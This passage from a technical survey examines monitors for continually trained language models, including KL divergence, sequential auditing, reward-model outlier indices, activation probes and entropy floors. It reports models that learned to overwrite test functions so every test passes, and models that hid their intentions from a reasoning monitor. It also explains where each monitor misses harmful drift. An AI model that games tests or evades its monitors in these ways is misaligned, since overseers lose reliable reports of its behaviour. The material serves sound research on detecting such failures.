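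Across the 18 trained checkpoints from both orders, the correlation between KL divergence and average accuracy was −0.68. It was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reversed one, which with nine checkpoints is indistinguishable from zero. The checkpoints are also not independent, since they come from three models and most continue from an earlier checkpoint. Paula and colleagues conclude that the divergence is useful for describing change but needs more validation before anyone uses it to set intervention thresholds.

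The table shows how hard it would be to choose an alarm threshold. An alarm at 3 nats would have gone off at Gemma's best checkpoint, when its accuracy was 12 points above the original model's. Gemma then lost 8 points while its divergence grew by only 0.7 nats. Qwen finished 3.3 nats from where it started and was 21 points more accurate. Entropy and margin wouldn't have reliably distinguished improvement from decline either. Gemma's margin had already dropped by 6.5 at its best checkpoint. Entropy rose as Gemma got worse but ended below its starting level in Llama, which also lost accuracy on the last task.

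### An audit with a limited rate of false alarms

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for outside auditors who can see a model's text but not its probabilities. The test is sequential, meaning that it examines the evidence as it comes in. The auditor needs a stream of prompts, access to the reference model and the current one, and a scoring function that gives each response a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. The auditor also chooses a tolerance ε, and the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε.

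The test takes the form of a bet that the models differ. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Give the next prompt to both models and score their responses, which gives b for the reference and b′ for the current model.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, whose output always lies between −½ and ½. The network has learned from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the reference.
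3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, announce that the model has changed. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores included and continue.

The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If it is no more than ε, the numerator in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε never exceeds e^ε, the auditor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20 and has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if they check after every prompt and never stop. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every prompt would not keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

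The number of prompts needed depends on how fast the wealth grows. Suppose the network's bets raise ln(wealth) by 0.01 per prompt on average when ε is 0. The wealth then takes about 300 prompts to reach 20, because ln 20 is about 3. A positive tolerance subtracts ε from the growth in ln(wealth) at every prompt, so ε = 0.005 doubles the number of prompts to about 600, and with ε = 0.01 the wealth no longer tends to grow.

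Richter and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0 on versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training, saved ten checkpoints, and scored responses for toxicity. The test detected the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had moved further. Overall, they report detecting changes with hundreds of prompts. When they compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. To help choose a tolerance, they also measured how far seven Llama variants were from the original, including the same model with different sampling settings.

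The guarantee covers a single comparison, but continual adaptation requires many. With a new checkpoint every five hours, α = 0.05 allows up to one false alarm roughly every four days for each behaviour the auditor follows. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces this to about one every seven months. The wealth must then reach 1,000 instead of 20, but this takes only about 2.3 times as many prompts because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

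A more serious weakness is that the test doesn't account for which prompts the two sets of scores came from. Suppose the score is 1 if the coding assistant asks a clarifying question and 0 if it doesn't, and 200 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous. The reference asks a question for 160 of the ambiguous requests and 40 of the clear ones. The new checkpoint does so for 40 of the ambiguous requests and 160 of the clear ones. Both ask questions 20% of the time, so the test will find no difference however long it runs, even though the chance that a request is ambiguous when the assistant asks a question has dropped from 80% to 20%. Running the test separately on ambiguous and clear requests would reveal the change.

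### Local changes and types of request

KL divergence compares the two checkpoints prompt by prompt, so it would detect this swap. Averaging it over all prompts can still hide a change that affects only a few. If the model shifts by 3 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the others, the mean rises by 0.03 nats, below the 0.05 tolerance used earlier. A shift of 3 nats is a big change in behaviour, such as a checkpoint always giving a reply that the reference gave one time in twenty.

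Averaging the divergence separately for each type of request makes a change in just one type much easier to detect. Suppose a type makes up a share w of n probes, its divergence rises by δ nats while the other types stay the same, and the divergence otherwise varies between prompts with standard deviation σ. The overall mean rises by wδ, with a standard error of σ/√n. The mean for the affected type rises by δ, with a standard error of σ/√(wn). Measured in standard errors, the rise for the affected type is 1/√w times the overall rise, or ten times as large when w is 1%.

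With 2,000 probes and σ = 1, the shift of 3 nats raises the overall mean by 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The mean over the 20 affected probes rises by more than 13 standard errors. Developers can improve detection further by using the same number of probes for each type instead of matching how often users make each kind of request. Checking more averages raises the chance of a false alarm. With 100 types and an alarm at three standard errors, about one checkpoint in eight would trigger a false alarm, but an alarm at four would almost eliminate this and still catch the shift.

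Monitoring by type also provides what is needed to work out an output's evidential meaning. By Bayes' theorem,

P(state | output) = P(output | state) × P(state) / P(output)

If the types are the states that matter to the reader, such as ambiguous and clear requests, the rate at which the model asks questions within each type is P(output | state). Each probe needs to be labelled as ambiguous or clear only once, because the label describes the prompt, which stays the same for every later checkpoint. The model's answers may change between checkpoints, so someone has to judge whether each new answer is correct.

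This works only for types of prompt that the developers have thought of. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and it might not have had a separate group of probes for people seeking praise either. Reading the outputs for the individual prompts where they changed most, whatever the prompt's type, gives some protection against missing a type.

### Monitoring internal representations

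Some monitors use a neural network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses those of a reward model with a bottleneck, which compresses each response into a list of numbers. Training penalises information in the list that does not help predict which responses people prefer. This should stop the model from rewarding irrelevant features such as length.

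They noticed that overoptimised responses were often far from other responses in this compressed space, and designed the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) to detect them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a sample of the current policy's responses and group those that are close together in the compressed space into clusters.
2. For each cluster C_i, find the distance d_i from its centre to the nearest response by the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
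3. Add up the distances, weighted by the number of responses in each cluster, so that CSI = Σ |C_i| d_i.

If 1,000 responses are all in clusters at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them move to a cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 590.

In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared, and stayed high. It remained much lower in a run against the reward model with the bottleneck. Miao and colleagues identified overoptimised responses by asking GPT-4 to look for known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetitive text. The agreement between outliers and overoptimisation therefore provides little evidence about kinds of overoptimisation that nobody had described to GPT-4. The index also requires a reward model with a bottleneck, because outliers in ordinary reward models were only weakly connected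 to overoptimisation.

Because step 2 uses the nearest earlier response, the index detects new kinds of responses but can miss a familiar response becoming much more common. A checkpoint that always gives a reply the old model gave one time in twenty could have an index near zero, despite a KL divergence of 3 nats. The bottleneck may also remove information that developers need. If the people who compared legal answers never checked whether the citations were real, then whether a citation was real would not help predict their preferences, and the index might miss invented citations.

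*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, tests each response individually instead of using clusters. It measures how far the response is from the earlier model's responses using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much those responses normally vary in each direction. It flags responses beyond a threshold that would flag about 1% of an unchanged model's responses if they followed a normal distribution. Across four models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking had clearly larger distances.

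### Stable concepts in a model that cheats

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined the policy's internals. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. The models learned to replace it with statements that always passed. After training, when given this access, the larger model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and the smaller one in 78.9%.

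To find out what had changed inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. In one shortcut pair, the writer sees that a metric counts closed support tickets, and decides in one sentence to close them without fixing anything and in the other to solve the underlying problem. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence and averaged the differences within 60 of the pairs. This average is a direction in activation space, and it correctly separated the sentences in the other 20 pairs.

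They extracted the directions separately from the original model, a model trained without access to the tests, and a model trained with access. For all three concepts, the trained models' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original model's, which is an angle of at most about 8 degrees. But the models' use of the shortcut direction changed a great deal. As cheating became more common, the activations during the models' own attempts scored higher along it. This score separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

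Because the directions are stable, developers can build a probe from the original model and keep using it on later checkpoints, at least over a run as short as this one (200 steps). The stability also suggests that training left these models' internal distinction between honest work and shortcuts largely intact.

Wu and Tang's results do not show that the models' outputs kept their meaning. A passed test was good evidence of working code before training but almost worthless afterwards. Bus conductors paid per ring would also still know what three rings stand for. Wu and Tang measured the directions while the models read sentences written by others, so the result does not establish that the models would use words such as "fixed" or "tested" in the ordinary way in their own writing. Three concepts in two small models are also a narrow basis for any general claim about stability.

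### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine several distances into one number for systems that repeatedly revise their own work. Their Goal Drift Index always compares the current response with the one from the start of the process, so it has a fixed reference. It is a weighted sum of four components:

| Component | Weight | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | Angle between numerical representations of the two responses |
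| Distributional | 0.29 | Distance between the sets of representations of earlier and recent responses |
| Structural | 0.21 | Changes in length, number of lines, lists and code blocks |
| Lexical | 0.12 | Difference in word frequencies |

If the semantic component is 0.2, the distributional 0.3, the structural 0.6 and the lexical 0.5, the index is about 0.35, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold to match people's judgements of drift on a small set of calibration tasks.

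Revision stops when the index exceeds the threshold, when the answer satisfies none of its constraints (such as valid code and no invented facts), or when the estimated risk of losing earlier gains gets too high. It also stops when quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or after 20 cycles.

Sahoo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on standard benchmarks for programming, mathematics and truthfulness, using 63 tasks for each. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three. They found no constraint violations in programming or mathematics but 170 in truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications.

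These results give little support for using the index to monitor continual adaptation. In each cycle, the system writes a prompt containing feedback on the last answer, and the paper describes no change to the model's weights. The feedback draws on a quality score that compares the answer with a reference solution, which might explain some of the improvement. Sahoo and colleagues argue that drift would probably have been worse without the safeguards, but they did not run the process without them, so we can't tell how much the safeguards contributed.

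The calibration also uses little data, with at most 54 observations to fit four weights and the thresholds. The paper gives the number of calibration tasks as six in one place and 18 in another. It also gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The second figure matches its count of 173 out of 189.

The truthfulness results are the most informative. The model broke its constraints only on this benchmark, yet the index averaged 0.354, only slightly higher than in programming and mathematics and well below the threshold. Apparently, a model can start to include invented facts in its answers without much change in their wording, format or general subject.

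### Distance and harm

All these monitors measure how far the output distribution has moved, which doesn't show whether the change is harmful or safe. Suppose a software library renames a function, and an update teaches the coding assistant the new name. If the probability of using the new name rises from 1% to 99%, the distribution moves about 4.5 nats on every request that needs the function, and all of the change is useful. Suppose another update makes the assistant more likely to run a command that deletes a user's files, raising the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The distribution then moves only about 0.006 nats.

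A small KL divergence limits how much the probability of any behaviour can change. Pinsker's inequality puts this limit at √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats, so a divergence of 0.02 nats on a prompt rules out any change larger than 10 percentage points on that prompt. This limit is useful for common behaviours, such as warnings and clarifying questions, but far too loose for rare behaviours that do great damage.

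Wang and colleagues similarly criticise KL divergence as a monitor, since a policy can exploit a reward model with little increase in divergence, for example by adopting a sycophantic tone. They favour signals from inside the network, but warn that a monitor which feeds back into training becomes another proxy. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning while continuing to exploit the task.

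Both the follow-up to *InfoRM* and Wu and Tang's paper use their monitors in this way. The first penalises responses with a large Mahalanobis distance, and the second penalises those with a high shortcut score. Wu and Tang's penalty reduced the larger model's cheating from 99.9% to 24.9%, but developers who adopt it need another way to detect the cheating that remains. Even developers who use a monitor only to reject checkpoints optimise against it to some extent, because over many rounds they select checkpoints that do not trigger it.

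## Entropy floors

Developers can measure a policy's entropy using only the current model, whereas comparing two checkpoints requires them to keep a reference model and run it alongside the new one. Training software commonly logs entropy at every step. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), entropy tends to fall, sometimes almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO. The model's average entropy per token dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

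An entropy floor is a lower limit on the policy's entropy. Developers can use it as an alarm, which stops training or prompts a review when entropy drops below the limit, or as a control, which adjusts training to raise entropy again. An alarm is useful only if low entropy tends to accompany a fault, while a control changes the policy even when there is no fault.

### Why rewarding success lowers entropy

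Suppose the coding assistant answers a request with one of three edits. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.3. The reward is 1 for a correct edit and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.7. An edit's advantage is its reward minus this average, so the advantage is 0.3 for either correct edit and −0.7 for the wrong one.

The model gives each edit a score, and the edit's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. On average, a simple update changes each score in proportion to the edit's probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for the common correct edit, 0.06 for the rarer correct one and −0.21 for the wrong one. Both correct edits earn the same reward, but the common one gains more because the model produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often. If small updates like this continue until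 the wrong edit is down to 1%, the common correct edit reaches 90% and the rarer one falls to 9%. Entropy drops from 1.03 nats to 0.36, partly because the model now produces the rarer correct edit less often.

Reinforcement can also raise entropy, for instance when a correct response contains an unusual token. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, distinguish four cases:

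| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Below-average response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their approximation, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e^−H, where H is the entropy at that point in the text. For the early checkpoint that warned 70% of the time, H was 0.61, so the threshold was 54%.

Most tokens that a model samples are likely ones, so the left-hand column matters most, and above-average responses cause most of the fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by excluding tokens with either negative or positive advantages from training. Entropy was 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens, and 0.88 without the positive-advantage ones. Hao and colleagues saw the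 same pattern.

Collapse can also bring training to a halt, because identical responses leave GRPO nothing to reinforce.

### The relation between entropy and performance

Some loss of entropy might simply be the price of better performance. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to training runs, which Zhang and colleagues give as

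R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, performance is 0.26 at H = 1, 0.47 at H = 0.5 and 0.60 at H = 0. Since entropy cannot go below zero, 0.60 is the ceiling, and a policy near it has almost no entropy left to trade for further improvement.

If this curve were a causal law, every entropy floor would limit performance. A floor at 0.2 would cap performance at 0.56, and a run that kept its starting entropy would never improve. But entropy and performance could also follow the curve because ordinary training changes both. In that case, keeping entropy high would not necessarily limit performance.

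Cui and colleagues also derived an estimate of how much each update changes entropy. Hao and colleagues compared it with the actual changes in three models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. Their own estimate reached a correlation of about 0.4, which still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

### Methods for pushing entropy back up

A fixed entropy bonus is the simplest control. The policy has to maximise

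expected reward + α × H(π)

and the developers choose α in advance. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried five values on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At α = 0.0001, entropy still sank towards zero. At 0.0005 and the three larger values, it eventually shot up and the model broke down. In another test with α = 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another, although all other settings were the same.

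He and colleagues therefore adjust the bonus during training:

1. Choose a target entropy, here 0.2, and set a coefficient c to 0.
2. At each training step, estimate the entropy from the responses the model has just produced.
3. If the entropy is at or below the target, add c × H(π) to the objective. Otherwise, add nothing.
4. Raise c by 0.005 if the entropy is below the target, and lower it by 0.005 if it is above.

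A single adjustment of 0.005 is as large as one of the fixed bonuses that broke the model. The method still works because step 3 switches the bonus off as soon as entropy recovers. He and colleagues describe the coefficient as never negative, but their update rule has no lower limit, so anyone who implements it should stop c at 0. Otherwise, 100 steps above the target would take c from 0 to −0.5, and when entropy fell below the target, the negative coefficient would push entropy down further.

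Jin and colleagues control entropy without an entropy bonus, by multiplying the effect of tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ. This weight starts at 0. At every step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above the threshold and falls by 0.05 if it is below, staying between 0 and 1. When entropy is low, the model therefore learns less from its successes and relatively more from its failures.

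Xu and colleagues don't use a threshold either. They estimate how much each token will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the two groups so that the estimated changes cancel. If the entropy-lowering tokens in a batch total 3 units and the entropy-raising ones total 1, the first group gets a weight of 0.5 and the second 1.5. This keeps entropy roughly constant, even when a decrease would be harmless.

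Several methods give extra weight to high-entropy tokens to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues point out that these tokens also undergo the largest changes in entropy, so once entropy has started to fall, the extra weight makes it fall faster. Jin and colleagues likewise found that one such method made collapse worse.

### Evidence from Skywork and *Revisiting Entropy*

He and colleagues used their adaptive floor in training the Skywork-OR1 models, which started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a coding benchmark rose from 43.6% to 57.5%. That gain came from the whole training recipe, so they also tested the floor separately. When they took four gradient steps on each batch of responses, entropy collapsed quickly and test scores no longer improved consistently. Adding the floor prevented the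 collapse and raised the scores, but entropy remained unstable, and they advise against using the floor with many steps per batch.

Without a floor, taking only one step per batch worked better than taking several. Entropy declined gradually, and after 2,700 steps the model averaged 57.7% on the same three benchmarks, almost exactly the released model's score. The multi-step runs probably collapsed because of old data, since after the first step the remaining responses in a batch come from an earlier version of the policy. Removing that cause was enough in this case, but developers who train and collect responses in parallel cannot always avoid old data.

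Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 ways and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. Each model made 64 attempts at every problem. The table shows some of the results, with ordinary GRPO taking four steps per batch.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy, mathematics | Solved at least once in 64, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks |
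|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Reweighting, threshold 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

The run with a threshold of 0.37 is the best test of Cui and colleagues' formula. Jin and colleagues set this threshold to the original model's entropy, measured on 1,000 training problems. Entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold, while accuracy more than doubled. Under the formula, a run that ends with the entropy it started with should have gained nothing, so the formula cannot be a general limit on what training can achieve. It may still describe runs in which nobody intervenes.

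Across all 19 versions, entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, a factor of 60, while accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Entropy alone was therefore a poor guide to how good each model was. The relationship also depended on the task. Lower entropy went with higher accuracy in coding (a rank correlation of −0.89) and with lower accuracy in following instructions (+0.63), while on most of the mathematics benchmarks entropy and accuracy were hardly related.

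The floors seem to have preserved some variety, since the models with higher entropy in the table solved more problems at least once. But the gains over ordinary GRPO are only about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and all the floors lowered average accuracy on the other tasks.

Calibration provides a stronger argument for a floor. Jin and colleagues compared the average probability per token in right and wrong answers. The original model generally assigned higher probabilities to its right answers. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident while its confidence became less informative. A fixed bonus with α = 0.001 reduced this effect and one with α = 0.002 reduced it more, while a negative coefficient, which lowers entropy, made it worse. Because Jin and colleagues set these coefficients themselves, the results are better evidence of causation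 than a correlation across finished models would be. However, they cover only four settings, and comparing probabilities does not show whether answers given with a stated confidence of 80% would be right 80% of the time.

### A search agent that overshot

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same problem on a small budget. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answered questions by running searches. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model kept proposing the same searches and answers, the responses in each group earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. Nothing crashed, and the reward could still look acceptable, so a developer who watched only the reward might have let the run continue.

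The second and third versions added a fixed entropy bonus. With a small bonus, entropy still collapsed, and with a large one, it rose until the model wrote incoherent text. Verma concludes that no constant setting could work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one update, so that rare but successful tokens can become more likely. This only delayed the collapse. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, however, Clip-Higher kept entropy at 0.54, far above its level after ordinary training.

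The fifth version used Clip-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues. It looks for tokens whose probability and advantage are both well above average and excludes about 0.02% of all tokens from the update. Entropy moved in smaller and smaller swings and settled near 0.73. Verma at first called this an equilibrium, but by step 750 entropy had drifted down to about 0.64.

Verma reports that accuracy on two validation sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750, and suggests that the gradual loss of entropy helped. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains probably amount to three more correct answers on one set and two on the other. These gains are too small to show that losing entropy helped, though they also give no sign that it did harm.

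### Entropy and the sampler

Settings that have little to do with what the reward favours can also change entropy. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, compared runs that differed only in how they treated responses that were too long to finish. Entropy fell in runs that left these responses out of the update and rose in runs that counted them as failures.

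The difference arose because the software sampled responses from a truncated distribution. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the sampler drops the least likely token, it draws the other two with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, but the training algorithm still computes its updates from the original three probabilities. With exact sampling, adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the average update. With the truncated sampler, adding a constant k changes the tokens' scores by amounts proportional to 0.07k, 0.03k and −0.10k, even though the third token is never sampled. A positive constant therefore sharpens the distribution, and a negative one flattens it.

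Such a constant can appear without anyone adding it. Suppose a group contains a correct response of 100 tokens with an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong response of 300 tokens with an advantage of −0.5. The two advantages sum to zero, but the average advantage per token is −0.25. Long responses fail more often, so counting unfinished responses as failures makes the per-token average negative, and entropy goes up. Leaving unfinished responses out of the update, while still counting them as zeros in the group's average reward, made the per-token average positive.

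With exact sampling, the two treatments gave indistinguishable results. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and truncated sampling, one run counted long responses as failures and did not correct the mismatch. Either of two corrections raised held-out accuracy by more than 8 percentage points over that run within ten steps. Counting long responses as failures tends to raise entropy, so an entropy floor would not detect the harm. Developers who monitor entropy also need an upper limit, and they should check their sampling settings before they attribute a change to the reward.

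### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

Even a correct measurement of entropy may measure the wrong kind of variety. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An early checkpoint flatters the user half the time and is frank the other half, with four equally likely wordings for each. A later checkpoint always flatters, in eight equally likely wordings. Both checkpoints have three bits of entropy because each has eight equally likely replies.

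| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 50%, in 4 wordings | 100%, in 8 wordings |
| Frank reply | 50%, in 4 wordings | Never |
| Entropy over wordings (nats) | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Entropy over meanings (nats) | 0.69 | 0 |

Entropy over wordings is ln 8 (about 2.08) at both checkpoints, so no floor on it could reveal that frank replies have disappeared. This entropy equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy over wordings given the meaning. The sum is 0.69 + 1.39 at the early checkpoint and 0 + 2.08 at the later one.

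Semantic entropy measures how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary in meaning. Developers sample several replies, group those that mean the same thing, and compute −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the replies. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders training questions from low to high semantic entropy, so that the model trains on harder ones later. Grouping is easy in mathematics, where replies with the same final answer belong together, but for advice a person or another model has to judge which replies are equivalent.

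Detecting a rare meaning also takes many samples. If a checkpoint is frank 5% of the time, the chance that all sampled replies are flattering is about 66% with eight replies and about 8% with 50. Semantic entropy is also zero for a checkpoint that is always frank, or one that always gives the right answer to a sum, so someone still has to read the replies.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a related mismatch in a training run. Early responses used varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 the model's responses settled into rigid patterns built on words such as "so" and "let". The paper associates this with an entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes too random to learn well. Token entropy can therefore be high while the reasoning becomes more uniform.

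An entropy floor would also fail to catch the coding assistant's needless clarifying questions. As the share of clear requests that prompted a question rose from 5% to 45%, the entropy of the choice between asking and editing on clear requests rose from 0.20 to 0.69 nats, close to the maximum. A floor is better suited to catching the missing warnings, since entropy fell as they disappeared.

### Meeting a floor with noise

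When a floor acts as a control, training optimises entropy, and a policy can meet the floor without giving meaningful probability to any sensible alternative. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens outputs its most likely token 98.8% of the time at each position and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. Its entropy is about 0.2 nats per token, enough to meet the Skywork target. A 500-token reply would contain about six random tokens, and every other token would be the model's most likely one.

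He et al. suspect that something like this explains the instability they saw. Their bonus covers the entire vocabulary, so it may raise the probability of many unwanted tokens. The scoring rule would discourage this only if it penalises garbled answers.

A floor on semantic entropy would prevent a model from passing with paraphrases alone. The model could still pass by giving different answers at random, some of them wrong. Using the floor only as an alarm removes most of this incentive, because no update then rewards entropy directly.

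### Choosing a threshold

An entropy threshold that suits one system can be useless for another. Verma's search agent started with an entropy of 0.188, so an alarm set at Skywork's target of 0.2 would have gone off before the first update. In another group of Verma's runs, on models with a different architecture, the highest sustained entropies were between 2.7 and 3.8, and the same alarm might never have gone off. Verma recommends comparing entropy only within a family of runs on the same task.

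Starting entropy can differ even with the same model and data. Jin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of about 17,000 problems, but its starting entropy was 0.37 in one study and about 0.25 in the other. The instructions, length limits or sampling settings may have differed. Jin and colleagues also found that less varied training sets generally led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set, so someone using an alarm based on the full set could have rejected a good model.

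Developers therefore have to measure a baseline for their own system. Jin and colleagues used the original model's entropy. If a model is continually adapted, developers could instead measure the entropy of checkpoints that did well in careful tests and set the alarm slightly below the lowest value. They should keep the prompts and sampling settings fixed, since a change in either could look like a change in the policy. Separate thresholds for each type of request are also worthwhile, because Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell faster on mathematics, the subject of the training, than on other prompts.

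How often to check depends on how fast entropy can fall. In Xu and colleagues' run, most of the drop in entropy occurred within 50 steps, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late.

A simple count of some behaviour may give an earlier or clearer warning. In other versions of the search agent, Verma saw the number of search steps per question jump about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb for those runs, Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. For the coding assistant, tracking how often it answered clear requests with a question would have revealed the problem that entropy did not show.

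## Held-out evaluation of a model that keeps changing

Suppose again that users of the coding assistant keep every sound edit and undo the faulty ones they notice. The developers train two candidate updates, and both raise the kept-edit rate from 88% to 91%.

| | Before | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits per 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Faults that users notice | 60% | 60% | 45% |
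| Kept-edit rate | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| Faulty, given that the user kept the edit | 9% | 7% | 12% |

With update A, the assistant makes fewer mistakes, while with update B it makes as many as before but users notice fewer of them. The developers cannot tell these cases apart from the kept-edit rate, and a larger trial would only measure the 91% more precisely. They need a second measurement whose errors differ from the proxy's. Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic for legal answers failed because it counted the same features as their proxy.

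### The divergence test

The divergence test compares the change in the proxy with the change in a held-out measure, which is not used to choose the updates. If the proxy rises while the held-out measure falls, the developers stop and examine the reward.

For the coding assistant, the held-out measure could be a set of programming tasks with hidden tests. These take minutes to run, but they miss any fault that nobody wrote a test for. Experienced programmers could also review a fresh sample of edits. They can notice unexpected faults, but they are expensive, and Wen and colleagues found that people under time pressure accept many wrong programs. A delayed outcome, such as whether an edit leads to a bug report within 30 days, is closer to what the developers care about. In those 30 days, a five-hour cycle will produce 144 more checkpoints, so the developers have to record which checkpoint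 wrote each edit.

Verma reports that in one run of the search agent whose entropy collapsed, reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of answers exactly matching the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's guide to such patterns also uses the share of response groups in which every response earned the same reward, since these groups give GRPO nothing to reinforce.

| Reward | Groups with identical rewards | Held-out accuracy | Likely cause | Advice |
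|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or some | Not yet moved | The reward lags behind learning | Continue |
| Flat | Many | Flat | Too little variation to learn from | Change the data, reward or grouping |
| Flat | Many | Rising | Hard prompts, with learning on the rest | Continue and inspect the mixed groups |
| Rising | Any | Falling | Reward hacking | Stop and audit the reward |

The guide has no row for the search agent's result, a flat reward with falling accuracy. Developers should treat this case like the last row, because in both the proxy did not reflect a decline.

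A held-out test also needs enough questions. Verma first tested one checkpoint of the search agent on about 36 questions from each of two datasets, and it scored 66.7% and 41.7%. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. Test settings can change scores even more. A 14-billion-parameter model in Verma's experiments beat its base model by 16.7 points under one setting but trailed it by 23.6 points with extended reasoning switched on. Checkpoints being compared therefore have to go through the same test script.

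Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old checkpoint solves 800 of 1,000 hidden tasks. The new one fails 60 of those and solves 30 others, for a total of 770. This 3-point drop has a standard error of about √90 / 1,000, or 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a separate set of 1,000 tasks for each checkpoint, the standard error would have been 1.8 points, and the same drop could easily have been due to chance.

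### How reuse wears out a test set

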